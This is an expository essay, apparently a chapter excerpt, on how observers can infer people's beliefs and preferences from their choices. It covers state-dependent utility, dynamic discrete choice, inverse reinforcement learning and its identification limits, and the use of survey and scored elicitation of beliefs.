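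A third response is to use evidence other than choices. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people to compare hypothetical lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance of "$50 and the operation has failed". Since the lottery supplies the probability, the answer reflects only utility, and the observer can then work out the belief from ordinary bets. But someone who thinks the operation has an even chance of failing can't make a real choice based on a 30 per cent chance, so the method relies on what people say they would prefer.

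### Actions that influence the state

In all these cases, the person bets on something they can't affect. In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze showed that bets can reveal more when the person can affect the outcome. His example was an archer betting on his own shots. If someone offers the archer $100 to miss, he will probably miss on purpose, which makes it harder to infer his confidence from any one bet. But because he can change the odds, it is also harder to explain the same choices by assuming different probabilities and offsetting them with different utilities.

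Suppose the archer thinks he will hit with probability 0.8 when someone pays him to hit and 0.1 when someone pays him to miss. A rival explanation could multiply his probability of hitting by some number a and his probability of missing by b, and adjust the utilities to compensate. If the value of money after a hit doesn't depend on which bet he took, a and b must be the same for both bets. But each new pair of probabilities still has to add up to one:

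0.8a + 0.2b = 1
0.1a + 0.9b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so there is no rival explanation of this kind. With only one of the equations, there would be infinitely many solutions, which is the ordinary tie. Baccelli proves the result for any finite number of states, provided the person can bring about at least as many different sets of probabilities as there are states, and none of these sets is a weighted sum of the others.

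To use this result, the observer needs to see how a person ranks bets whose odds the person can influence in many different ways. The observer must also assume that every way of influencing the odds takes the same effort. These are strong conditions, and the surgeon's case doesn't meet the first because he isn't performing the operation.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, proposes that the observer should influence the state instead. In his version of Aumann's example, a man is paralysed and his wife privately believes he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would wrongly conclude that she gave him a 90 per cent chance of recovering. Given her actual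 belief, her limit implies that she values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers, which is an extreme ratio.

Now suppose the husband enters a trial of a promising drug, without knowing that he is in it. The experimenters give him the drug or a placebo with equal probability and tell his wife the odds, but not which he received. They then use bets or payments for accuracy to find out how likely she thinks it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Suppose her answers are 0.125 and 0.75.

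Let r be the overall probability she gives to his recovery during the trial. Her two answers, weighted by r and 1 − r, must average to the 0.5 chance of a placebo:

0.125r + 0.75(1 − r) = 0.5

This gives r = 0.4. The probability that he has the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, which is her original belief about his recovery without the drug. The same calculation gives 0.7 for his recovery with the drug.

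The method works because each bet only requires the wife to compare amounts of money within one state of her husband's health, either recovered or not. Within that state, she gives money the same weight whether he had the drug or the placebo, so the weight cancels. Once the observer knows her belief, the observer can infer from her insurance choice how her utility depends on his health.

The observer must see the wife's choices for each possible state of her husband's health and know the odds that he gets the drug rather than the placebo. The wife must believe those odds. She must also think that the drug affects his health and the placebo doesn't, and once she knows his health, she must not care which he had. A drug with lasting side effects would break this last condition. Tsakas acknowledges that the condition can't be tested, just as Savage's assumption of equal weights can't. But the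 observer can choose an intervention for which the condition is plausible, whereas it isn't plausible that the wife doesn't care whether her husband recovers.

Few observers can arrange a drug trial, so Tsakas also suggests using evidence of uncertain quality. The experimenter tells the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are unrelated to the truth. The experimenter then asks her how likely the doctor is to be a charlatan if her husband recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. The arithmetic is the same, with the charlatan in place of the placebo. This method is much cheaper and also works when the outcome is already settled but unknown to her. In both versions, the payments must be her only incentive when she answers. Tsakas imagines an employer who wants to use the wife's belief to decide whether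 to extend the husband's contract, and will do so only if his chance of recovery is above 80 per cent. If she knew that, she might well choose her answers to help him get the extension.

### Reading beliefs from choice frequencies

A different approach uses the fact that people don't always make the same choice from the same options. *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu, 2016) assumes that a person receives private information before each choice. The observer can't see this information, so the choices look random, but their frequencies reveal how the person's beliefs vary.

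Lu's main tool is the test act, an option that gives the same payoff in every state. Suppose Dana sees the sky each morning before betting, but the observer doesn't. The observer offers her a choice between a guaranteed t units of utility and a ticket worth one unit if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If the value of a prize doesn't depend on the weather, the ticket's expected utility equals the probability she assigns to rain, so she picks the ticket when that probability is above t. If t is 0.5 and she picks the ticket on 40 per cent of mornings, she thinks rain is more likely than not on about 40 per cent of mornings. By varying t from 0 to 1, the observer can work out the whole distribution of her beliefs.

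*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adapts this method to study people who expect others to judge their decisions with hindsight. In the paper's example, a physician decides whether to make an experimental treatment available before seeing a patient's diagnostic report. The treatment would raise the expected benefit to the patient from 6 to 6.5, but it would also raise the benefit achievable with perfect hindsight from 8 to 10, giving critics more to complain about. A physician who cares enough about such criticism will not make the treatment available.

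An observer who sees only which sets of treatments a physician prefers can't separate how much she knows from how much she fears scrutiny. A well-informed physician who fears it greatly may have the same preferences as a less informed one who fears it less. Once the set is fixed, though, scrutiny doesn't affect which treatment she picks, because the best possible result in hindsight is the same whatever she picks. How often she picks each treatment therefore depends only on her utility and her information. Cheung and Wang first identify her utility from her choices between lotteries that don't depend on the patient's condition. They then identify the distribution of her beliefs by comparing many different acts with test acts. Once both are known, her preferences over sets of treatments reveal how much she fears scrutiny, provided that she sometimes prefers a smaller set to a larger one.

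This does separate belief from motive, but it does not settle which explanation of Dana's bets is correct. Cheung and Wang assume that utility depends on the prize and not on the state, and Lu (2015), the working paper behind the 2016 article, explicitly makes the same assumption. Suppose test acts suggest that Dana's belief in rain is 0.75 on cloudy mornings and 0.33 on clear ones. If a pound is worth four times as much to her on a dry day as on a rainy one, the same choices imply beliefs of about 0.92 and 0.67.

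Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows how to remove that assumption by comparing choice frequencies under two information conditions, one strictly more informative than the other. For example, suppose that when Dana bets without seeing the sky, her choices fit equal weights and a belief of 0.5. When she can see it, they fit beliefs of 0.75 on the 40 per cent of mornings that are cloudy and 0.33 on the rest, which average 0.5. On the rival explanation, her belief is 0.8 when she can't see the sky but averages only about 0.77 when she can. Someone who updates correctly can't expect to become less confident on average by looking out of the window, so the observer can reject the rival explanation. Lu also proves that one condition is enough if the observer knows how the information relates to the state. In this case, equal weights imply that Dana expects clouds on 40 per cent of mornings,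 and the rival explanation implies 52 per cent.

This reasoning assumes that clouds appear about as often as Dana expects, which is a limited form of rational expectations. If she were wrong about how often they appear, her average belief after looking outside could differ from her belief beforehand, and the observer might reject the true explanation.

The observer also needs many choices. Dana must face the same tickets repeatedly, against many certain payoffs and with different information, while her tastes stay the same. Lu allows the observer to use a group of people instead, but they must all have the same tastes. Tsakas regards the number of observations as the one potential drawback of Lu's method, whereas his own method needs only two of the wife's beliefs. Outside a laboratory, people seldom face the same options repeatedly, and their choices often change which options they have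 later.

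## What sequences of choices can and cannot reveal

When a choice affects what happens next, an observer has to work out whether the person wanted its immediate result or something it would lead to. Suppose Ana now posts once a week, and the site shows each post to either a small or a large audience. People forward her jokes, so the week after a joke she gets a large audience. The week after a photo she gets a small one. Her likes, in hundreds, are:

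| Audience this week | Joke | Photo |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 3 |
| Large | 7 | 9 |

Each week, a photo would get her 200 more likes than a joke. But posting a joke gives her next post the large audience, which adds 600 likes whatever she posts. If a like next week is worth half as much to her as a like now, the joke loses her 200 likes this week and gains her the equivalent of 0.5 × 600 = 300. She should therefore post a joke every week, even though a photo would always get more likes that week.

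### Markov decision processes

Ana's problem is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice. It has states (the two audiences), actions (the two posts), a reward function r(s, a), which gives the utility she receives at each step, and a probability p(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. She multiplies a reward by a discount factor β, here 0.5, for each week she has to wait for it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

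Write V(s) for the total discounted reward Ana can expect from state s if she chooses well from then on. The value of an action is its reward now plus the discounted value of where it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

If she always posts jokes, V is 14 with a large audience (7 + 3.5 + 1.75 and so on) and 1 + 0.5 × 14 = 8 with a small one. With a small audience, a joke is worth 8 and a photo is worth 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. With a large audience, a joke is worth 14 and a photo is worth 13, so the joke is worth 1 more in both cases.

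Real people are less consistent, so the models add noise. Economists usually attribute it to things the person knows and the observer doesn't, such as Ana's mood. Computer scientists usually produce it by adding a reward for varied behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, show that the usual versions of the two approaches lead to the same formula for the policy π, the probability of each action in each state:

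π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σᵦ exp Q(s, b), where b runs over all the actions

The value of a state becomes V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). Both formulas measure reward in units of the noise. In Ana's case, the noise raises the values slightly, but the joke's value is still 1 higher than the alternative's, so she posts it 73 per cent of the time.

Rawat and Rust summarise the whole calculation as π = f(β, r, p), where p is the person's belief. If Ana believed that her posts had no effect on her audience, she would consider only the immediate loss of 2 from a joke, and would post jokes 12 per cent of the time.

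### Why two fields run the calculation backwards

Anyone who only wants to predict Ana's next post can count her earlier ones. Knowing her rewards becomes useful when her circumstances change, or when someone wants to make better choices for her than she makes herself.

Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice, and they mostly want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust's example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. Because the tax had hardly varied, past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues used the way car owners bought and traded cars under the high tax to infer their preferences, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better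 off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Computer scientists call their version inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward that somebody has written down. This works for chess, but nobody knows how to write the reward for scrambling an egg. One alternative is to infer it from the behaviour of people who can scramble eggs. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers at Google inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

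Both groups therefore observe π and want to infer r. They can recover r uniquely only if no other combination of discount factor, rewards and beliefs gives the same π.

### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust show by counting that the discount factor, rewards and transition probabilities can't all be inferred from a policy without further assumptions. With S states and A actions, a policy contains S(A − 1) free numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. They count 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A numbers for the discount factor, rewards and transition probabilities, respectively. For 10 states and 3 actions, the policy provides 20 numbers, but there are 1 + 20 + 300 = 321 to infer.

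The exact total depends on what one counts. The survey fixes one reward in each state; otherwise there would be 30 rewards. It also counts all 300 transition probabilities, although 30 of them follow from the rest. Counting 30 rewards and 270 probabilities instead would bring the total to 301, which makes no practical difference.

In Ana's case, greater patience can offset doubt about her jokes. Suppose she is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, but believes that a joke brings a large audience only 62.5 per cent of the time. The joke then gains her 0.8 × 0.625 × 6 = 3, as before, and she behaves the same way. An observer therefore can't tell whether she is patient but doubts her jokes, or impatient and sure they will work.

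Economists often deal with p by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations), and they often set β in advance. These assumptions remove most of the unknowns but do not identify the rewards. In the larger example, the policy provides only 20 numbers to determine 30 rewards, which leaves 10 free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that, in general, even an observer who knows the policy, the discount factor and the transition probabilities perfectly is left with one free number for every state.

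### From choice probabilities to action values

Part of the inversion does work. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another and taking logs gives:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Ana posts jokes 73 per cent of the time and photos 27 per cent, and log(0.73/0.27) is about 1, so the observer learns that a joke is worth about 1 more to her than a photo. The noise in her choices helps, because if she posted only jokes, the observer would learn that a joke was worth more to her but not how much more.

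But Q includes everything she expects to follow from the post. The difference of 1 could combine an immediate reward of −2 with a future gain of 3, as it does in this example, or it could be an immediate reward of 1 with no future gain.

For any behaviour, we can even construct a reward function that fits it perfectly. If the reward for each action is the log of the probability that the person takes it, r(s, a) = log π(a|s), and every state has a value of zero, then Q(s, a) is also log π(a|s). Putting this into the choice formula returns π(a|s), because the probabilities add up to one, and the value of each state is log 1 = 0, as assumed. For Ana, this means a reward of −0.31 for a joke and −1.31 for a photo, whatever the audience. This reward function describes a person who likes doing whatever she tends to do and never looks ahead. Its perfect fit is no evidence that it is true, since the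 same construction would have fitted equally well if she had mostly posted photos. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly treat the person as short-sighted in this way.

### Potential-based shaping

The log reward belongs to a large family. Take the true reward r, choose any number h(s) for each state, and define:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

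This adds h to the person's reward when they arrive in a state and subtracts h when they leave it. With discounting, the two cancel exactly over a whole sequence of choices, except for the h subtracted when the person leaves the starting state, which they can't avoid. Every plan's total therefore changes by −h(s), where s is the starting state, so the ranking of plans stays the same. In terms of action values, Q_h(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s). The observer sees only differences between the values of actions in the same state, and h(s) cancels out of those.

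This is potential-based shaping, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) introduced as a way to add rewards in training without changing what the system should end up doing. The log reward is the case where h(s) = V(s), since Q(s, a) − V(s) is log π(a|s).

For Ana, keep h at 0 for the small audience and vary it for the large one. Setting it to 4 or 6 gives two new explanations of her behaviour:

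| | Wants likes (h = 0) | Wants an audience (h = 4) | Enjoys jokes (h = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a joke, small audience | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reward for a photo, small audience | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward for a joke, large audience | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Reward for a photo, large audience | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Jokes as a share of posts now | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Jokes if every post gets a small audience | 12% | 50% | 73% |

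If Ana wants likes, she puts up with jokes for the sake of the audience they bring. If she wants an audience, she doesn't mind what she posts, but a large audience is worth 2 more to her than a small one. If she enjoys jokes, she doesn't care who sees them. The three explanations are observationally equivalent for as long as the site works as it does now. (The log reward is the last one with 4.31 subtracted from every entry.)

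These explanations predict different behaviour if the site changes. Suppose it starts showing every post to a small audience, and Ana knows this. If she wants likes, she no longer has a reason to post jokes and mostly stops posting them. If she wants an audience, she can no longer affect its size, so she chooses at random whether to post a joke. If she enjoys jokes, she carries on as before. No amount of data from the old site would have shown which of these to expect.

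The shaping rewards cancelled out only under the old transition probabilities. The "enjoys jokes" explanation assigns a reward of 4 to a joke in front of a small audience: 1 for the likes and 3 for the large audience that used to follow. When the large audience stops following, the 3 should disappear, but the observer has already counted it as part of the pleasure of joking. If the shaping reward depended on the audience Ana actually got next, it would adjust, and all three explanations would still predict the same choices. That is why Ng and colleagues could prove that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, while an observer who infers a fixed reward for each action has no such guarantee.

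If an observer lets the reward depend on the next state, there is a further ambiguity, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls S′-redistribution. Only the average reward of an action affects the choice. If a post is equally likely to reach the large or the small audience, a reward of 10 for the large one and nothing for the small one is equivalent to 5 for each, as long as the chances stay the same. Choices also can't reveal rewards in situations the person never reaches. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), those situations and shaping are the only sources of ambiguity when the starting point and transition probabilities are fixed and the reward depends on the state and action.

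### Choosing one reward from the family

To get a single answer, researchers add an assumption about the reward. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies the one missing number per state. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it. Computer scientists sometimes assume instead that the reward depends only on the state.

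Each assumption gives a unique answer for Ana, but the answers differ. An economist who assumes a photo is worth 3 whatever the audience will conclude that she enjoys jokes, while a computer scientist who assumes the reward depends only on the audience will conclude that she wants an audience. Both models fit her posts perfectly, but if she wants likes, both will wrongly predict what she does when the site changes.

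When the assumption is roughly right, the benefits can be large. Fu and colleagues designed a method that separates the reward from the effects of the environment, and proved that it works if the reward depends only on the state and each action's result is certain. They tested it on a simulated four-legged ant. After they disabled two of its legs, the ant could use the inferred reward to learn a new way of crawling. An ant trained by a method without this separation failed completely. Rawat and Rust warn of the same failure in self-driving cars, where a reward inferred from city traffic may include features of the city and mislead the car on country roads.

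Some predictions are safe without any such assumption. Suppose the site pays Ana a bonus for posting photos, the observer knows the bonus is worth 1 to her, and the audiences don't change. All three explanations then predict that she will post jokes half the time, because adding the same known amount to the reward for photos in each one keeps them equivalent. Rawat and Rust cite results by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that entire classes of predictions are robust in this way. In this example, predictions become unsafe when a change affects what Ana's actions lead to. Observing her under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities would also narrow the family to a single reward function plus an unknown constant.

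### When the person may not be rational

All of this assumes that Ana is good at getting what she wants, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, false beliefs, forgetfulness and biases. In their setup, an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and wants to infer both the reward function and the planner from this policy.

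Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line: use a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing, and just happens to follow the policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
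- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The last pair is an example of a general method. If a planner and reward fit the observed choices, so do the same reward with its sign reversed and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, because the two reversals cancel. For example, Ana would behave exactly the same way if she wanted likes and pursued them sensibly as she would if she hated likes but reliably chose the actions that earned them.

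Watching her on a different site helped with shaping, but it doesn't help here, because the reversed Ana would do the same as the ordinary one there too. The stakes for anyone trying to help her are as high as possible, since what is best for one Ana is worst for the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to quantify the general risk in terms of regret, which is the gap between the best result a helper could have achieved and the one it did achieve. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

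### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Nobody believes that Ana is trying to avoid likes and is terrible at it, and one might hope that this is because that explanation is more complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can generate it in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs above consist of the policy and a few extra symbols, so they are among the simplest explanations. Reversing the signs also adds almost nothing to the length, since a program that finds the smallest number is no longer than one that finds the largest. The argument only works in a programming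 language where such basic operations are short, because in a sufficiently contrived language any explanation could be the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than these. It would have to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. A reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. If people have goals and act on them imperfectly, it might be hard to find a shorter program than one that first works out the goals and then adds the imperfections. The conjecture would then be false, but simplicity would still not favour the reasonable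 explanation over its reversed version, and mistaking one for the other is about the worst error a helper could make.

### How people manage it

People constantly infer each other's goals and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers as much as to computers. They conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. Some are about which goals a person is likely to have, for example that people rarely want to be disliked. Others are about what counts as acting sensibly.

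Some of the assumptions used to infer preferences from choices involve a judgement about how people ought to choose. In one well-known experiment, people offered different prices for the same goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A complete record of their behaviour would show that they pay more when the digits are high, but not that this is a mistake while paying more for better chocolate is a preference. Almost everyone would make this distinction, but they would be relying on a view of what counts as a good reason. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be without a further premise.

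An observer needs to assume very little to rule out the possibility that Ana always does the opposite of what she wants. Ordinary cases like Ben's loss of nerve about his joke are harder, because sensible people disagree about whether a fear is part of what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures and between people, and that one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Asking Ben what he wants still requires assumptions, because his answer is also behaviour that the observer has to interpret.

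Knowing how a person reached a choice might help reveal what they wanted. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version of the poker game, Alice could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is high, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is low. Both procedures lead to the same call, but an observer who could see which one she used would know whether she was after the money or Bob. The observer would still have to work out which part of her brain represented the chance of winning, which is itself a hard problem.

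Most practical methods assume a particular planner, typically a rational one with noise. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which a system learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is already known. The system can infer the goal even from very bad attempts at the task, and nobody has to describe the demonstrators' mistakes. But it relies on people behaving in new tasks as they did in the training tasks, and somebody has to supply the rewards for the training tasks. Supplying them is easy when an experimenter has told people which object to pick up, but much harder when the question is what people want from their lives.

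## Assuming or measuring what people believe

Most researchers who infer goals from behaviour assume that people choose sensibly, given what they believe. They then have to assume or measure those beliefs. They can assume that people know the true probabilities, assume only that beliefs lie within a plausible range, or ask people what they believe. Where the goal is already clear, they can instead infer the beliefs from behaviour.

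### Assuming that people know the odds

An observer who assumes rational expectations can estimate the true probabilities from past events and use them as the person's beliefs, which leaves only the goal to infer. The observer would count how often Ana's jokes had brought her a large audience and assume that she expected the same in future. If the site changed how it chose audiences, the observer would work out the new odds and assume that Ana knew those too.

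Manski (1991) argued in *Adolescent Econometricians* that this assumption had left economists unable to explain why young people go to college. The benefit of a degree is mostly extra income many years later, but economists had hardly ever asked students how much more they expected to earn.

Suppose Maya would give up at most £30,000 in fees and lost wages to take a degree. That figure combines the extra income she expects from the degree with how much she likes or dislikes studying, measured in pounds.

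| Extra income Maya expects | Value she puts on studying itself | Apparent goal |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | −£20,000 | income, despite disliking study |
| £10,000 | £20,000 | enjoyment of study, with some income |

Suppose Maya would pay at most £30,000 for a degree. An observer who calculates that degrees add £50,000 to income, and assumes that she knows this, will conclude that she dislikes studying. But if she expects a degree to add only £10,000, she must enjoy studying. Now suppose a report convinces her that a degree adds £20,000. The most she would pay falls to zero if she dislikes studying, and rises to £40,000 if she enjoys it.

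Economists had made very different assumptions about students' beliefs. Manski describes one study in which students expect to earn the average income of earlier graduates in their subject, another in which they know how income depends on ability, and a third, which he co-wrote, in which they compare their own test score with the college's average. The first study included a survey of the incomes students expected in various occupations, but Manski says the analysis of that survey gives no evidence on whether the assumption was realistic.

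He also doubted that students could know the true figure. They can see what graduates earn, but not what the same graduates would have earned without a degree. People who go to college also differ from those who don't, so comparing the incomes of the two groups can mislead. Economists have the same problem. They had far more data than students, but had still reached different answers in perhaps hundreds of studies.

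Manski's formal model shows how far an observer can misjudge people's preferences by making a wrong assumption about their beliefs. Suppose a degree adds £60,000 to the income of more able students and £20,000 to that of less able ones, and that ability has no effect on how much people enjoy studying. Students can't see how graduates' incomes vary with ability, so they all expect the average gain, £40,000. More and less able students therefore enrol at the same rate. An economist who assumes that students know their own gains will expect the more able to enrol more often. Finding no difference, the economist will wrongly conclude that students don't care about income. In fact, if a degree added more to everyone's income, more of them would enrol.

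Experience does not always correct such errors. If more able people also enjoy studying more, they will enrol at higher rates, and the average graduate will earn more than a typical school leaver would with a degree. Each new generation expects a degree to bring the average graduate's income, and its graduates do earn that much on average. But less able students still overestimate what they would earn with a degree, and the most able underestimate it. Manski calls such expectations "fulfilled yet systematically incorrect".

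The best-known defence of rational expectations compares people to an expert pool player, who can predict where a ball will go without knowing any physics. Manski (2017) replies in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* that a pool player learns from many shots in a stable environment. Someone choosing whether to go to college has no such chance. This seems a good reason to doubt that people have rational expectations about major decisions they make once or twice, though the objection is weaker for a daily commute.

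### Assuming a range of beliefs

The observer may be unsure how much income Maya expects but confident that it is between £10,000 and £50,000. The value she puts on studying is £30,000 minus the income she expects, so it lies between −£20,000 and £20,000, and the observer can't tell whether she likes studying. If better evidence narrows the range of expected income to between £35,000 and £50,000, the value lies between −£20,000 and −£5,000, and she must dislike it.

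The same procedure works for more complicated choices. For each belief in the range, the observer finds and reports every goal that would have produced the observed behaviour. Reporting the belief at which the conclusion changes is also useful. For example, Maya dislikes studying if she expects more than £30,000 and enjoys it if she expects less, and readers can judge which expectation is more likely.

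A choice that doesn't depend on the disputed belief can narrow the range further. Suppose Maya would take an equally long course with no qualification only if somebody paid her £10,000. If she feels the same about the work in both courses, studying is worth −£10,000 to her, and she must expect a degree to add £40,000. If the result had been £90,000, the observer would have had reason to doubt either the original range or the assumption that she feels the same about the work in both courses.

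The range of goals is often too wide to be very useful. It can also be wrong. If Maya expects £80,000, studying is actually worth −£50,000 to her, well outside the reported range. But some questions have the same answer for every belief in the range. Maya would certainly enrol if the cost fell to £25,000 and nothing else changed, because the degree is worth £30,000 to her whatever combination of income and enjoyment makes up that value.

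### Asking people

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, so they avoided asking about beliefs. Manski pointed out that they nevertheless readily used survey answers about people's backgrounds, choices and incomes. Since about 1990, economists have become more willing to ask about beliefs. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argued that surveys should ask for probabilities.

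Older surveys mostly asked people to describe likelihoods in words. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, asked people whether they were very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their job in the next year. Such answers are hard to compare, because one person might say "fairly likely" about a 30 per cent chance and another about a 70 per cent chance. They also don't provide the number that the choice rule needs. The Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans, has therefore asked for the "percent chance" that the respondent will live to 75 or beyond.

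Numerical answers can be hard to interpret. Koşar and O'Dea (2022) report in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* that too many answers fall at exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Someone who says 50 may mean that the chances are even, may be rounding, or may have no idea. It can also be unclear which number in a model an answer corresponds to. For example, one survey asked migrants how long they wanted to live in Germany. Their answers could have been averages, most likely values or something else, and the researchers who used the survey treated them as medians.

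People may also predict their own behaviour badly. In 2016, the Health and Retirement Study asked some people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was poor. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers with what people were doing in 2018. The answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points, but estimates based on actual behaviour were smaller.

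Méango and colleagues argue that inaccurate answers can still show how people differ. A job-seeker who gives a 90 per cent chance of accepting every job described probably cares less about pay than one who says 90 per cent for well-paid jobs and 10 per cent for the rest, even if both exaggerate. They therefore use the answers to group similar people, then study how people in each group actually behave.

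### Paying for accurate answers

Researchers sometimes pay people according to how accurate their stated beliefs turn out to be. A scoring rule is a formula for the payment, and a good one gives people a reason to report their true beliefs. Suppose a researcher asks Ben for the probability q that his joke will land and pays him, in pounds:

- 100 × [1 − (1 − q)²] if it lands
- 100 × [1 − q²] if it doesn't

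This is the quadratic rule. If Ben's true belief is p, his expected payment is:

100 × [1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²] = 100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²]

His report, q, affects only the last term, (p − q)², which is zero when he reports his true belief, p, and positive otherwise. Reporting his true belief therefore gives him the highest expected payment.

Without the squares, Ben could expect to earn more by misreporting his belief. Suppose the researcher paid £100 × q if the joke landed and £100 × (1 − q) if it didn't, where q is the probability Ben reports. If his true belief is p, his expected payment in pounds would be 100 × [1 − p + q(2p − 1)]. If p were 0.2, he would do best to report 0, and anyone who thought success more likely than failure would do best to report 1.

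Even under the quadratic rule, Ben gains little by being precise. If his belief is 0.2, he expects £84 from reporting 0.2 and £83 from reporting 0.3. Someone who finds it tiring to think about probabilities may not bother for an extra £1.

The argument also assumes that Ben wants the highest average payment. If he is risk-averse, he will move his report towards 0.5, accepting a lower average to make the two possible payments more equal. If his utility is the square root of his payment, for example, he does best to report about 0.26 when his belief is 0.2 and about 0.32 when it is 0.27.

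That second error is enough to change what an observer concludes about his goal. If Ben values every like equally, he should post the joke only when its chance of landing is above 0.3, so with a belief of 0.27 he posts the photo. But an observer who believes his report of 0.32 will think he passed up the post with more expected likes, and may decide that he doesn't care about likes.

One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. The researcher uses the same formula to set Ben's chance of winning a fixed prize. Ben either wins the prize or doesn't, so it no longer matters how much he values different amounts of money. If he maximises expected utility, he wants the highest chance of winning, which he gets by reporting his true belief.

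Neither kind of payment solves the problem of state-dependent utility. On one explanation of Dana's bets, she gives rain a probability of 0.8 but values money four times as much on dry days. Under the quadratic rule, she would then do best to report 0.5, just as she would if she believed 0.5 and valued money equally in any weather. The payments are bets on the weather, so they can't reveal more than her other bets did. An unpaid question could distinguish the two cases if she answered it honestly.

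### How measured beliefs change the conclusions

Structural models describe a person's goal, beliefs and way of choosing in equations, and researchers estimate the unknown numbers from data. Koşar and O'Dea discuss a 2008 study in which Delavande used such a model to estimate what women want from contraception. She asked women how likely they thought each method was to lead to pregnancy, cause side effects or protect them from sexually transmitted diseases, and combined their answers with data on the methods they chose. The women's beliefs varied widely, and the estimated preferences changed when the model used these beliefs instead of assuming that every woman held the same accurate ones.

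Suppose many women avoid a reliable contraceptive because they wrongly think it often fails. An observer who assumes the women know the true failure rate will conclude that they care little about preventing pregnancy, or that they strongly dislike something else about the method. If the observer knows what the women actually believe, he or she can see that they avoid the method because they care about preventing pregnancy.

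Beliefs about survival have a similar effect on estimates of patience. In a standard model of saving, people multiply the value of future consumption by a discount factor and by their chance of being alive to enjoy it. Suppose someone gives consumption in ten years 60 per cent of the weight they give consumption now. If they think they have a 95 per cent chance of living that long, their discount factor for the decade is about 0.63. If they think the chance is 75 per cent, it is 0.8. An observer who uses official life tables will therefore mistake a person who fears dying young for an impatient one. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) cites a finding by Heimer and colleagues that mistaken beliefs about survival lead young people to save 30 per cent too little and retired people to spend their savings 15 per cent more slowly.

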